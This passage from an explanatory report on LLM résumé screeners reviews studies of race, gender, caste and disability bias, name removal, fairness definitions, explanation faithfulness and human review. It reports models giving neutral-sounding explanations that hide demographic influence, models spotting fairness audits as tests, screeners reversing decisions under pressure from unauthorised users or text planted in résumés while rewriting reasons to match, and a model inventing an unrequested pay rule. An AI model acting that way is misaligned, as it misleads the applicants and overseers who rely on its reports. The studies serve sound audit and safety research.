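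In the table, a positive gap favours white or male names and a negative one Black or female names. Parentheses mark gaps that chance could easily explain. The column of differing verdicts is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Advanced (%) | Race gap (points) | Race pairs with differing verdicts (%) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91 | +2.12 | 5.8 | +1.92 |
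| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | (−0.35) | 9.5 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | −0.61 | 3.8 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | −3.01 | 15.2 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | −0.70 | 4.1 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | (−0.16) | 3.7 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | −0.37 | 8.1 | (−0.03) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13 | (−0.16) | 11.7 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44 | −1.04 | 9.2 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58 | −0.40 | 6.9 | not tested |
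| Qwen3.5 397B | 49 | −1.04 | 5.6 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78 | (−0.14) | 7.4 | (+0.11) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | −0.67 | 2.3 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65 | −1.60 | 5.9 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants by about as much as large American employers did in the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, where the gap was 2.1 points. Every later model had either no clear race gap or one that favoured Black applicants. The race gaps of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast and the gender gap of Gemma 4 31B are no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested.

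Most of these gaps correspond to impact ratios close to 1. The ratio is about 0.98 for race with GPT-3.5-turbo and about 0.93 with Llama 3.1 8B. The lowest ratio, about 0.79, is for men with Claude 3 Haiku, because that model advanced only a quarter of applicants.

GPT-OSS-120B selected white and Black applicants at nearly equal rates but did not always treat them equally. It gave the two applicants different verdicts in 11.7% of race pairs, favouring the white applicant 1,382 times and the Black applicant 1,421 times, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Random variation between runs may explain some of these differences, but the audit did not measure how often a verdict changed when the name stayed the same.

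Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't test it, and the evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model. Models of similar age also differed, with a clear race gap for the small Llama model and none for the larger one.

The one-word answers limit what the audit can show. A model that rated one applicant above another would still answer "yes" to both if both were well above its threshold. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of applicants, which left little room for its answers to differ between them. The researchers also switched off reasoning in the models that allow it, whereas an employer may leave it on. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning on for two models in a similar test, a small rating advantage for Black applicants moved closer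 to zero. Gao and colleagues also gave the models each job's title, company, location and date but not its requirements, so the models had little to judge the applicants against.

### Studies that found something else

Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear bias by race or gender in their main test of five newer models. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups in hiring, lending and medical triage remained significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models advanced 56% of applicants, with a gap of 0.2 points between Black and white applicants. The test used only 12 basic profiles for each field, so it provides little evidence about unusual résumés.

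Salary estimates show a bias in favour of men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini, on 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had 12 versions, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The models estimated salaries in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the men's versions.

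Names caused only part of that difference, because the men's and women's versions also used different descriptions, such as "technical lead" and "people manager". In a further experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models, the researchers varied the two separately. When the description stayed the same, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models, but had no clear effect in GPT-4o-mini. In the senior role, they produced a clear increase only in Llama. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all four models and both roles.

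A biased salary estimate may still accurately predict what men and women now earn. It does harm when an employer uses it to set pay, because new offers then repeat past inequality.

Names can also affect the summaries that recruiters read instead of résumés. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected nearly a million summaries from four small or older models, changing only the applicant's name. Three sentences of each summary reported facts and the fourth assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The facts stayed largely the same, but the assessment occasionally changed greatly. For one chief executive's job, Llama's summary listed "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management" under another. The second phrase sounds more like proven experience.

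The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score the applicants from 1 to 10. With a cutoff of 6, two versions of the same applicant fell on opposite sides in 5.6% of comparisons when GPT-4o-mini scored the résumés and in 8.8% when it saw only the assessment sentence. For Gemma, the figures were 2.9% and 10.2%. When the models saw the full summary, the figure was 4.4% for both, so the factual sentences offset much of the assessment sentence's effect.

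When GPT-4o-mini scored résumés directly, some groups consistently did better than others. When it scored only the assessments, no group had a clear advantage, even though more individual verdicts changed. The second system would have passed an audit of group averages. Most of the large changes occurred in cases where the assessment also changed when the researchers reran the same résumé with the same name. An employer can therefore find many of these cases by generating the assessment twice, without knowing anyone's race or gender.

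Older retrieval models showed the reverse of the usual pattern in newer chatbots. In a 2024 study, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find the résumés closest to a job description. According to Keita and colleagues, these models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Nghiem and colleagues cite the study among those that found white-associated names ranked higher than Black-associated ones. The result is mainly of historical interest for current chatbots, but employers still have to test any retrieval step that comes before the chatbot.

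### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between audits comes from the tasks they test. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in Gao and colleagues' interview decisions but gave men's versions higher salaries in Keita and colleagues' main test. These results are compatible because the 300-résumé experiment suggests that descriptions rather than names produced most of the model's salary difference. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found the same split between hiring and pay in one study.

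A model's fairness also depends on the prompt. Keita and colleagues found that telling a model to base the salary on the name alone widened the gender gap in eight of ten cases, although the model still received the whole résumé. Castleman and colleagues found that models forced to choose among equally qualified applicants picked white men least often, though GPT-5 was nearly even-handed. Adding realistic details about a company to a prompt can also bring back a bias that a simple fairness instruction had removed.

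Audit results also vary by model and by job. In the same forced choices, the disadvantage for white men shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German. Finding no bias in how one model chooses software engineers therefore doesn't show that the model is unbiased for every other job.

Some models may behave differently in an audit because they recognise it as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications with different names and later asked, without any hint, what the request was for. The models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the applications differed in quality. Gao and colleagues showed one applicant at a time, which makes a test less obvious, but their models may still have recognised the well-known names.

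These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in several ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes.

### Disability, age, caste and nationality

Most audits test race and gender in the United States. There is less evidence on other groups, although field experiments suggest that employers discriminate against disabled and older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities, according to a review that Keita and colleagues cite.

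American application forms often ask about disability. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, found that models favoured applicants who stated that they had no disability over otherwise identical applicants who disclosed one or declined to answer. An employer can avoid this problem by keeping the form's answers out of the prompt, but that won't help when the résumé itself reveals a disability. An earlier study found that disability-related awards lowered GPT-4's ranking of a résumé.

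The main evidence on age is Guey and colleagues' survey of models' opinions, in which the models whose answers favoured older workers also described applicants with employment gaps as equally capable. Testing how models treat individual older applicants would require pairs of résumés that differ in graduation date but show the same relevant experience. Gao and colleagues kept age constant within each pair, so their study does not test this.

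Roy and colleagues tested for bias by caste, which surnames can signal in India. They made 80 versions of each résumé, using surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, and other surnames for comparison. They found no significant average difference in scores or shortlisting. But in one case, GPT-OSS-120B scored "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same technology job, after giving both 85 on a stronger version of the résumé. Only the first surname was in the protected group. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, and the researchers selected these cases afterwards, so the cases are evidence of unstable scoring more than of caste bias. Earlier Indian studies have had mixed results on whether caste affects shortlisting.

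Nationality is harder to assess because a name can suggest nationality, race and religion at once. Keita and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies includes only one test of stated nationality, which measured suggested jobs and salaries rather than judgments of applicants. The style of English can have a separate effect, as it seemed to in the scoring of Indian and British interview transcripts. There is little evidence on religion beyond research on video interviews in which a headscarf changed an applicant's personality score.

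Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss bias against people with a particular combination of characteristics. If a screener advances 60% of Black women and white men but 40% of Black men and white women, and the four groups are the same size, it advances half of each race and half of each gender. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

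Anzenberg and colleagues compared real applicants by race, by gender and by both together. GPT-4.1's lowest impact ratio was 0.72 by race and 0.87 by gender, but 0.60 by both together. Some of that drop is expected, because the lowest of 14 ratios will usually be lower than the lowest of seven, especially if some groups are small.

### Would removing names solve the problem?

Anonymous applications are the most obvious remedy for bias. Supporters argue that bias enters through the name and that the rest of the résumé doesn't reveal the applicant's group, so a model that judges only the rest will be fair.

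Names cause some bias. If two résumés differ only in the name, removing it makes them identical, so any difference a paired-name test then finds is random variation. But removing names will help little if a model already has almost no name gap. It also doesn't remove the effect of wording, which Keita and colleagues found in every model they tested separately.

Even without a name, a résumé usually contains clues to the applicant's group. A women's college or a historically Black university can reveal it, as can a language, an address or membership of a society for Black engineers. A career gap can suggest motherhood or illness. Writing style can also be a clue, and a 2024 study found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) concludes that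 hiding protected characteristics fails disabled applicants and those with several marginalised identities because other details still reveal those characteristics. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, reported in 2018, marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

An employer could remove these clues too, but many of them are also qualifications. Being president of an engineering society shows leadership experience, whoever its members are. Deleting a career gap can make three years of experience look like five. The job may require a language that the applicant lists.

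A model may produce unequal results even when it can't identify anyone's group. Anzenberg and colleagues removed names, locations and contact details from every résumé before any model saw it. The lowest impact ratios by race still ranged from 0.64 for o3-mini to 0.81 for DeepSeek R1. GPT-4o scored 77% of Asian applicants above the cutoff, compared with 69% of white, 66% of Black and 59% of Native American applicants. Match Score, from the researchers' own company, had the highest ratio, at 0.96.

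These ratios show that removing names doesn't guarantee similar selection rates. They don't show that the models discriminated, because they don't account for differences in qualifications or in the jobs people applied for. Remaining clues may also have played a part.

Removing names is still worthwhile, because it is easy and a name is no evidence of whether someone can write SQL. But the employer should keep voluntary information about race, gender and disability in a separate file that the screener can't read. Without that information, nobody can check whether anonymous screening has unequal results.

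### Equal treatment or equal outcomes?

Some disagreement about fairness would remain even if every audit found the same result. Gao and colleagues hold that a screener should not favour any group. On this view, applicants compete as individuals, and a qualified man whom Claude 3 Haiku rejects gains nothing from the advantages other men have elsewhere. Castleman and colleagues add that, in practice, a screener that favours a group to correct an old bias may let identity outweigh qualifications. Equal treatment is also relatively easy to test by changing an applicant's name.

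People who put outcomes first reply that an unfair screener can pass such a test. The wording screener above would pass while rejecting 40% of the qualified people in group B. Qualifications also partly reflect who could afford a degree or got a first job through family friends, so treating everyone's résumé alike can preserve old disadvantages. If many employers use the same model, they may all reject an applicant it underrates. Selection rates can reveal such problems even when nobody knows the cause.

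Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, offer a way to separate the two concerns. They built 60,800 résumés from American population statistics, so that education, experience, names and addresses vary together as they do among real people. They then divide the difference in scores between two groups into a direct effect of group membership, a part that runs through job-related qualifications and a part that runs through clues such as names and addresses:

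$$\text{total gap} = \text{direct} + \text{qualifications} + \text{clues}$$

Suppose group A scores 6 points higher than group B on average, with 4 points due to education and experience, 1.5 to names and addresses, and 0.5 to group membership itself. Both sides could agree that the 2 points from names, addresses and group membership are unfair, but they would still disagree about the other 4, because the method assumes that education is a legitimate reason for a higher score. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the details could be sorted differently.

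Equal error rates are a partial compromise because they protect qualified people in every group without requiring the employer to advance anyone unqualified. Castleman and colleagues found similar error rates across race and gender when one of their constructed candidates was clearly better. With real applicants, however, the selective labels problem makes these rates hard to measure.

An employer that finds a low impact ratio should therefore examine its requirements before it changes anyone's score. If a degree requirement excludes many people from one group and engineers without degrees do the job equally well, dropping the requirement makes outcomes more equal and still holds everyone to the same standard. If the requirement does predict good work, the employer has to choose between more equal outcomes and a uniform standard, and audit results can't settle that choice.

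## Explanations: what a stated reason shows

A fairness audit shows how a screener treats groups, but not why it rejected a particular applicant. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model, which will almost always produce a fluent answer. Suppose a model rejects an applicant for the backend job and writes that her résumé shows no SQL experience. People who call such a system interpretable may mean one of four things.

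| What the employer has | What it means in this case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible reason | Backend jobs need SQL, so the rejection makes sense | Read the reason |
| A consistent reason | The job requires SQL and the résumé doesn't show any | Compare the reason with the résumé and the employer's rules |
| A faithful reason | The missing SQL caused the rejection | Add SQL to the résumé and see whether the verdict changes |
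| Knowledge of the model's internal workings | Someone knows which computations turned the text into a rejection | Measure and alter those computations |

Suppose the stated reason for rejecting an applicant is that her résumé lacks SQL. The reason is consistent but not faithful if the résumé does lack SQL, but the model rejected her because of a career gap and would have done so even if she had listed SQL. It is faithful but not consistent if the model rejected her for lacking SQL because it overlooked a line about PostgreSQL.

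An explanation can be unfaithful by omitting something that influenced the answer or by citing something that didn't. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call these failures incompleteness and unsoundness in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. They illustrate incompleteness with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

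A rejected applicant needs a consistent reason so that she can spot a factual mistake, such as a parser that dropped "SQL" from her résumé. If she wants to know what to improve, the reason must also be faithful. Otherwise she may spend months learning SQL and be rejected again for the same hidden reason. A recruiter reviewing a single application mainly needs a reason she can check against the résumé, so that she can judge the applicant herself. An auditor needs to know what actually drives decisions across many applicants, because a hundred consistent reasons can hide a pattern. Plausibility alone is not enough for any of the three. Knowing how the model works internally can also help the auditor, but it would be of little use to an applicant or recruiter.

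### Neutral reasons for unequal decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals bias. They gave models real résumés from information technology and changed only details that signalled race and gender, such as names and pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles. When the prompt was otherwise simple, the models recommended candidates from all groups for interviews at nearly equal rates.

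The researchers then added realistic details to the prompt, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Gaps across the study reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

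The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to give brief reasoning before the answer. It returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. An employer who tested the first prompt and then added a sentence about high standards would have brought the bias back without knowing it.

Karvonen and Marks looked for signs of the bias in the written reasoning, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender. In another test they examined, Claude 4 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its verdict depended on the demographic details for 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned those details.

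In a published example, the model assessed the résumé of an IT specialist with a military career twice, once under the name Tamika Williams and once under the name Todd Baker. Both times it listed similar strengths and the same two concerns, the government background and the résumé's format. It accepted Williams on the grounds that "the core IT skills are transferable" and rejected Baker partly for "lack of modern tech company experience". A recruiter who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to object.

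Names and pronouns must have influenced some of the decisions, because random variation between runs would not favour the same groups so consistently. Baker's rejection and some of the 63 reversals could still have been random. The gaps may differ in size in current screeners, because the models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and the prompts contained no detailed job requirements.

### Editing the model's activations

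Since warnings in the prompt had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the influence of race and gender inside the model. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space, so that a point's position along the direction shows how strongly the concept is present. The method has four steps, which the researchers carried out for each layer:

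1. They ran the model on two sets of invented texts, for example about white and about Black people, and averaged the activations of each set to get $\mathbf{r}_+$ and $\mathbf{r}_-$.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its standard deviation $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$, so that naturally variable numbers would not dominate. Scaling the result to length 1 gave the race direction $\mathbf{u}$. They found the gender direction in the same way.
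3. They calculated where each average lies along the direction and took the midpoint, $b = \frac{1}{2}(\langle \mathbf{r}_+, \mathbf{u} \rangle + \langle \mathbf{r}_-, \mathbf{u} \rangle)$.
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved the activations $\mathbf{v}$ of every token to the midpoint of both directions:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \sum_{d \in \{\text{race, gender}\}} \left( \langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u}_d \rangle - b_d \right) \mathbf{u}_d$$

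Suppose the texts about white people average 4 along the race direction and those about Black people average 2. The midpoint is 3. Tokens at 3.8 and 2.1 both move to 3, while other information about the applicant stays largely the same.

The edit typically reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5 points. It also worked on résumés without names, where the only hint of race was membership in the alumni network of a college such as Howard, a historically Black university, or Georgetown.

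The table shows two side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last two columns show the share of applicants the model advanced in the realistic setting. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Advanced before | Advanced after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
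| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the share of applicants advanced mainly to correcting bias. That can't fully explain why Gemma 3 12B's average rate rose by 13.5 points. If two equally large groups are 12 points apart and both move to a rate between them, the average changes by at most 6 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient, so an employer would have to reset its cutoff. MMLU scores don't show whether the edited model still picks the better-qualified applicant.

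This edit requires reading and changing the activations while the model runs, which takes access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let customers exchange text with their main models but don't release the weights. Karvonen and Marks could therefore test the edit only on four open-weight models, although GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini showed the same bias. An employer that uses a closed model would have to ask the provider to make the edit.

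In the experiment, moving activations along the race direction shrank the gap, so the model's internal representation of race probably helped to cause it. The written reasoning did not give an auditor this evidence. But the method covers only characteristics that someone thought to look for, in this case whether an applicant was Black or white and male or female. It also doesn't explain why the model rejected any particular applicant.

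### Inferring the weights from the scores

An auditor without access to a model's internals can work out what it rewards by changing applications systematically and recording the scores. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), who all work for the French freelancer marketplace Malt, did this for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They built 10,800 profiles of software developers and 16 project briefs, and had the model rate the chance of hiring from 0 to 10 for all 172,800 combinations. Each attribute varied independently of the others, so, for example, experienced developers were no more likely than beginners to have a master's degree.

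The researchers then fitted a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum that comes closest to the model's scores:

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the score of a reference candidate who fits the brief in every respect and has a European man's name. Each $x_k$ is 1 if a candidate differs from the reference in attribute $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\beta_k$ is the resulting change in score, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score the formula doesn't account for. Because the attributes varied independently, each $\beta_k$ measures the average effect of changing that attribute alone.

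| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the brief requires | −2.25 |
| No completed projects or ratings on the platform | −1.2 |
| Clearly different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Similar but not identical technical skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
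| Arabic man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

By this formula, a developer with too little experience and clearly different skills scores 2.95 points below the reference. The regression also showed that the model lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.6 points when a developer's daily rate differed from the client's budget, even if the developer was cheaper. Nobody had asked for this rule. In one justification, the model treated a low rate as a possible sign of limited experience. Some clients might agree, but others would not expect cheaper candidates to lose points.

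The formula had an R² of 0.90, so it accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the formula's typical error is about $1.3 \times \sqrt{0.10}$, or 0.4 points. A more flexible method that allows attributes to interact reached an R² of only 0.93, so a weighted sum describes these scores well.

The close fit doesn't show that Gemini calculates a weighted sum internally, because very different computations can give similar results, or that the weights are sensible. A high R² also depends on which candidates the researchers included. A third of the profiles had too little experience, and by the published figures, differences in experience alone account for about two thirds of the variation. If every applicant had enough experience and the formula's errors stayed the same size, R² would fall to about 0.7, so the formula would be a poorer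 guide to a shortlist of similar candidates, where recruiters most need guidance.

R² can also stay high when a model treats groups differently, if the differences are small. Hoffmann and colleagues tested for this by letting each weight vary by group:

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \theta g + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \sum_k \lambda_k x_k g + \varepsilon$$

where $g$ is 1 for members of the group, $\theta$ is the group's difference in score when everything else matches the reference, and $\lambda_k$ is the extra reward or penalty for attribute $k$. Men with Arabic names started 0.026 points lower. The penalty for having no reputation on the platform was 0.068 points harsher for them, but the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points milder. For women, the model was stricter about low rates and experience in a different industry, but more lenient about lack of experience. Such differences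 can cancel out, so an audit of average scores would miss them.

The researchers conclude that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups. That seems too strong, since a penalty of about 1.2 points grows only to about 1.27. The difference would matter only to someone very close to a cutoff. Changes to the task had larger effects. When the model ranked three candidates instead of scoring them, skills became by far the most important factor and names mattered more. For a job writing web content, women's names lowered the average score. These results, like those from Roy and colleagues' comparison of decision interfaces, cover only one model doing one task.

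### When explanations do predict behaviour

The results on bias might suggest that a model's explanations are worthless, but Mayne and colleagues found that they contain real information. Their test treats an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model first answered a question about a person, such as whether an employee would leave soon, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted how the first would answer about a similar person who differed in one or two characteristics. It made this prediction once with the explanation and once without. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the measure is

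$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the share of correct predictions from 72.5% to 82.1%, which means 35% fewer wrong predictions. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, this reduction ranged from 11% to 37%.

In one example, a woman in her thirties had an entry-level sales job, low pay and less than three years at the company. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Claude's stressed her low pay and a job that was junior for her age and education. The researchers then described a similar woman with a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. As their explanations suggested, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude that she would leave. The five models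 asked to predict these answers all got both right when they had the matching explanations, and both wrong when the researchers swapped them.

Much of the benefit doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced explanations from the GPT-5 family with ones that other companies' models had written for the same answers, the gain fell only from 36% to 32%. A model's own explanations did better in all five model families, but only by 2 to 4 points.

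A faithful explanation can also describe a bad judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of who would leave were right in only 37 to 39% of cases. Its explanation in the example helps a manager predict the model's next forecast, but doesn't give the manager a reason to believe that forecast.

### Why an explanation can help and still hide bias

An explanation can help an observer predict most decisions and still omit a factor that affects a few. If changing the applicant's name would reverse 12 of every 100 verdicts, an observer who expects verdicts to depend only on skills and experience would still predict the other 88 correctly. Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help on average, whereas Karvonen and Marks looked for cases where race or gender made a difference.

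Mayne and colleagues also found serious failures. Depending on the model, 6 to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated that a white, never-married woman earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and explained this mainly by her job as a manager. When the woman was Black and divorced, with the same job, the model changed its answer, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across all the income questions, however, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race or sex changed, so models also explain ordinary factors badly.

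The instructions may be part of the reason explanations leave out race and gender. Luo and colleagues added a hint about the answer to factual multiple-choice questions and measured how often models mentioned the hint when it had changed their answer. On a scale where 1 means always, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.23. When the prompt told it to ignore such hints, they influenced it less often, but its score fell to 0.02. Warnings against discrimination could have a similar effect on a screener's explanations, though this experiment did not involve hiring.

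A recruiter can therefore treat a factor named in a model's explanation as moderate evidence that it affected the output. But the absence of race from an explanation is almost no evidence that race had no effect.

Luo and colleagues suggest changing the decision to fit the explanation. A second model lists the facts in the prompt, marks those that the explanation cites and deletes the rest. The first model then decides again from the shortened prompt alone. If the explanation for the backend applicant cites only SQL and testing, the second model deletes her name and college. In the tests with hints, the correlation between how much each part of the prompt influenced the answer and how often explanations cited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B.

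The method needs no access to the model's weights, but it has risks in hiring. If the first explanation omits Docker, a preferred skill, the second decision will ignore it. The applicant's name may also have influenced which facts the first explanation cited. An employer would have to test the method on résumés, which Luo and colleagues did not do.

### Reasons that change under pressure

Roy and colleagues tested whether a model's stated reasons stay consistent with the résumé when someone tries to influence the decision improperly. The attempts came either from users who lacked the authority to change a decision or from text inside the résumé. The researchers compared each model's assessment with and without the attempt in 2,191 cases where the original decision went against the attempt's aim.

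| Model | New faults when the decision was reversed | New faults when it was unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 42 of 42 | 5 of 491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 of 24 | 3 of 606 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 19 of 19 | 0 of 392 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 609 |
| All four | 93 of 93 | 8 of 2,098 |

In one reversed case, the model changed its rating of a requirement from "not met" to "met" and wrote a new explanation to match, although the résumé's evidence was the same. In another, the verdict changed but the reasons still supported the old one. Software could catch this mismatch by comparing the verdict with the listed requirements, but someone has to compare the assessment with the résumé to catch the first fault.

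Finding faults in all 93 changed decisions is less surprising than it looks, because if neither the evidence nor the rules have changed and the original decision was right, no honest justification for the opposite decision exists. The 8 faults among unchanged decisions are rare, but an employer who checked only whether the decision had changed would miss all of them. The study measured consistency, not faithfulness. It also gives examples of faults without explaining how the researchers identified them, so its exact counts deserve some caution.

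Some exceptions are legitimate, for example when an HR administrator waives the SQL requirement for a strong candidate. Roy and colleagues argue that the record should show that the résumé contains no SQL and that the administrator waived the requirement. If it marks SQL as "met", an auditor can't tell whether the decision was an authorised exception or an error.

### Does giving a reason make a decision accountable?

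An employer is accountable for a decision if it has to justify the decision and correct it when it is wrong. A reason given by the model achieves that only if several other conditions are met, although vendors and employers may argue that the reason is enough.

The reason has to describe the applicant correctly. This is the easiest condition to check if the employer keeps the original résumé as well as the parsed text, which may have lost information.

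The stated reason also has to have influenced the decision. The explanations for Williams and Baker show that a model can write a plausible case for either decision on the same résumé. To test the reason for the backend rejection, the employer could add evidence of SQL to the résumé and run the screener several times, then do the same with the original résumé, changing only the name. If the applicant is still rejected with SQL but passes under another name, the stated reason was not decisive.

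An explanation can faithfully report a bad reason. If Gemini marks down a developer for charging too little and gives that as its reason, the explanation is faithful, but the client may never have wanted such a rule. Someone has to decide which grounds are acceptable before the screener applies them to thousands of people.

Finally, a person must have the authority to change the decision, because a model can produce an explanation but can't answer a complaint or take responsibility for a mistake. Whether recruiters notice bad reasons and when applicants have a legal right to an explanation are separate questions, but the employer has to keep the résumé, the prompt, the model's version and any exceptions that staff approved regardless. Without these records, nobody can test the stated reason by adding SQL to the résumé and repeating the decision, so the applicant has to take the reason on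 trust.

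## Human review: when a person can correct the model

Employers often answer doubts about a screener by saying a person checks its decisions. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. The figure doesn't show how long reviewers spend on an application or how often they change the result.

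Reviewers can make errors of over-reliance (following wrong advice) or under-reliance (ignoring correct advice). A recruiter over-relies if she accepts the model's claim that an applicant has no SQL experience when his résumé mentions PostgreSQL. She under-relies if the model correctly reports that an applicant has never written automated tests, which the job requires, and she advances him anyway because she liked his cover letter.

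For yes-or-no decisions, let $p$ be the share of the model's verdicts that are right, $o$ the share of wrong verdicts the reviewer accepts, and $u$ the share of right verdicts she overturns. The share of correct decisions after review is then

$$A = p(1-u) + (1-p)(1-o)$$

Suppose the model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the reviewer accepts 60% of its wrong decisions and overturns 5% of its right ones. She corrects 4 mistakes and adds 4.5, so her review makes the results slightly worse. If all mistakes are equally serious, review helps only when more than half of the reversals are correct.

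### The case for a human in the loop

A system has a "human in the loop" if a person takes part in its decisions. The argument that this makes a screener safe rests on five premises:

1. The reviewer sees the cases the model got wrong.
2. She has evidence that doesn't come from the model.
3. She has time to examine it.
4. She can recognise an error.
5. She has the authority to overrule the model.

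A reviewer who meets all five conditions can correct the model. If one of them fails, mistakes can get through however conscientious she is.

### Applicants the reviewer never sees

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the backend job and a recruiter reviews the 60 the model ranked highest. If 30 qualified people are among the other 940, she can't find them by reviewing the 60 more carefully. The initial search or a fixed filter may have removed them, her screen may show only the top of the ranking, and the software may send the rejections automatically.

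Zhao and Wei distinguish automated intermediate decisions from final decisions made by people. A hiring process can contain both, so an employer can truthfully say that a person chose the new engineer even though software alone rejected most of the applicants.

Recruiters may also choose not to check the model's decisions. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. One said she didn't have to double-check whom her screening tool filtered out, because she trusted it. Another could "almost blindly" forward the 15% of candidates that an AI agent had approved, yet she felt in control because she was responsible for the agent and had given it its instructions. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so the interviews don't show how common these habits are.

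### Independent evidence, time and authority

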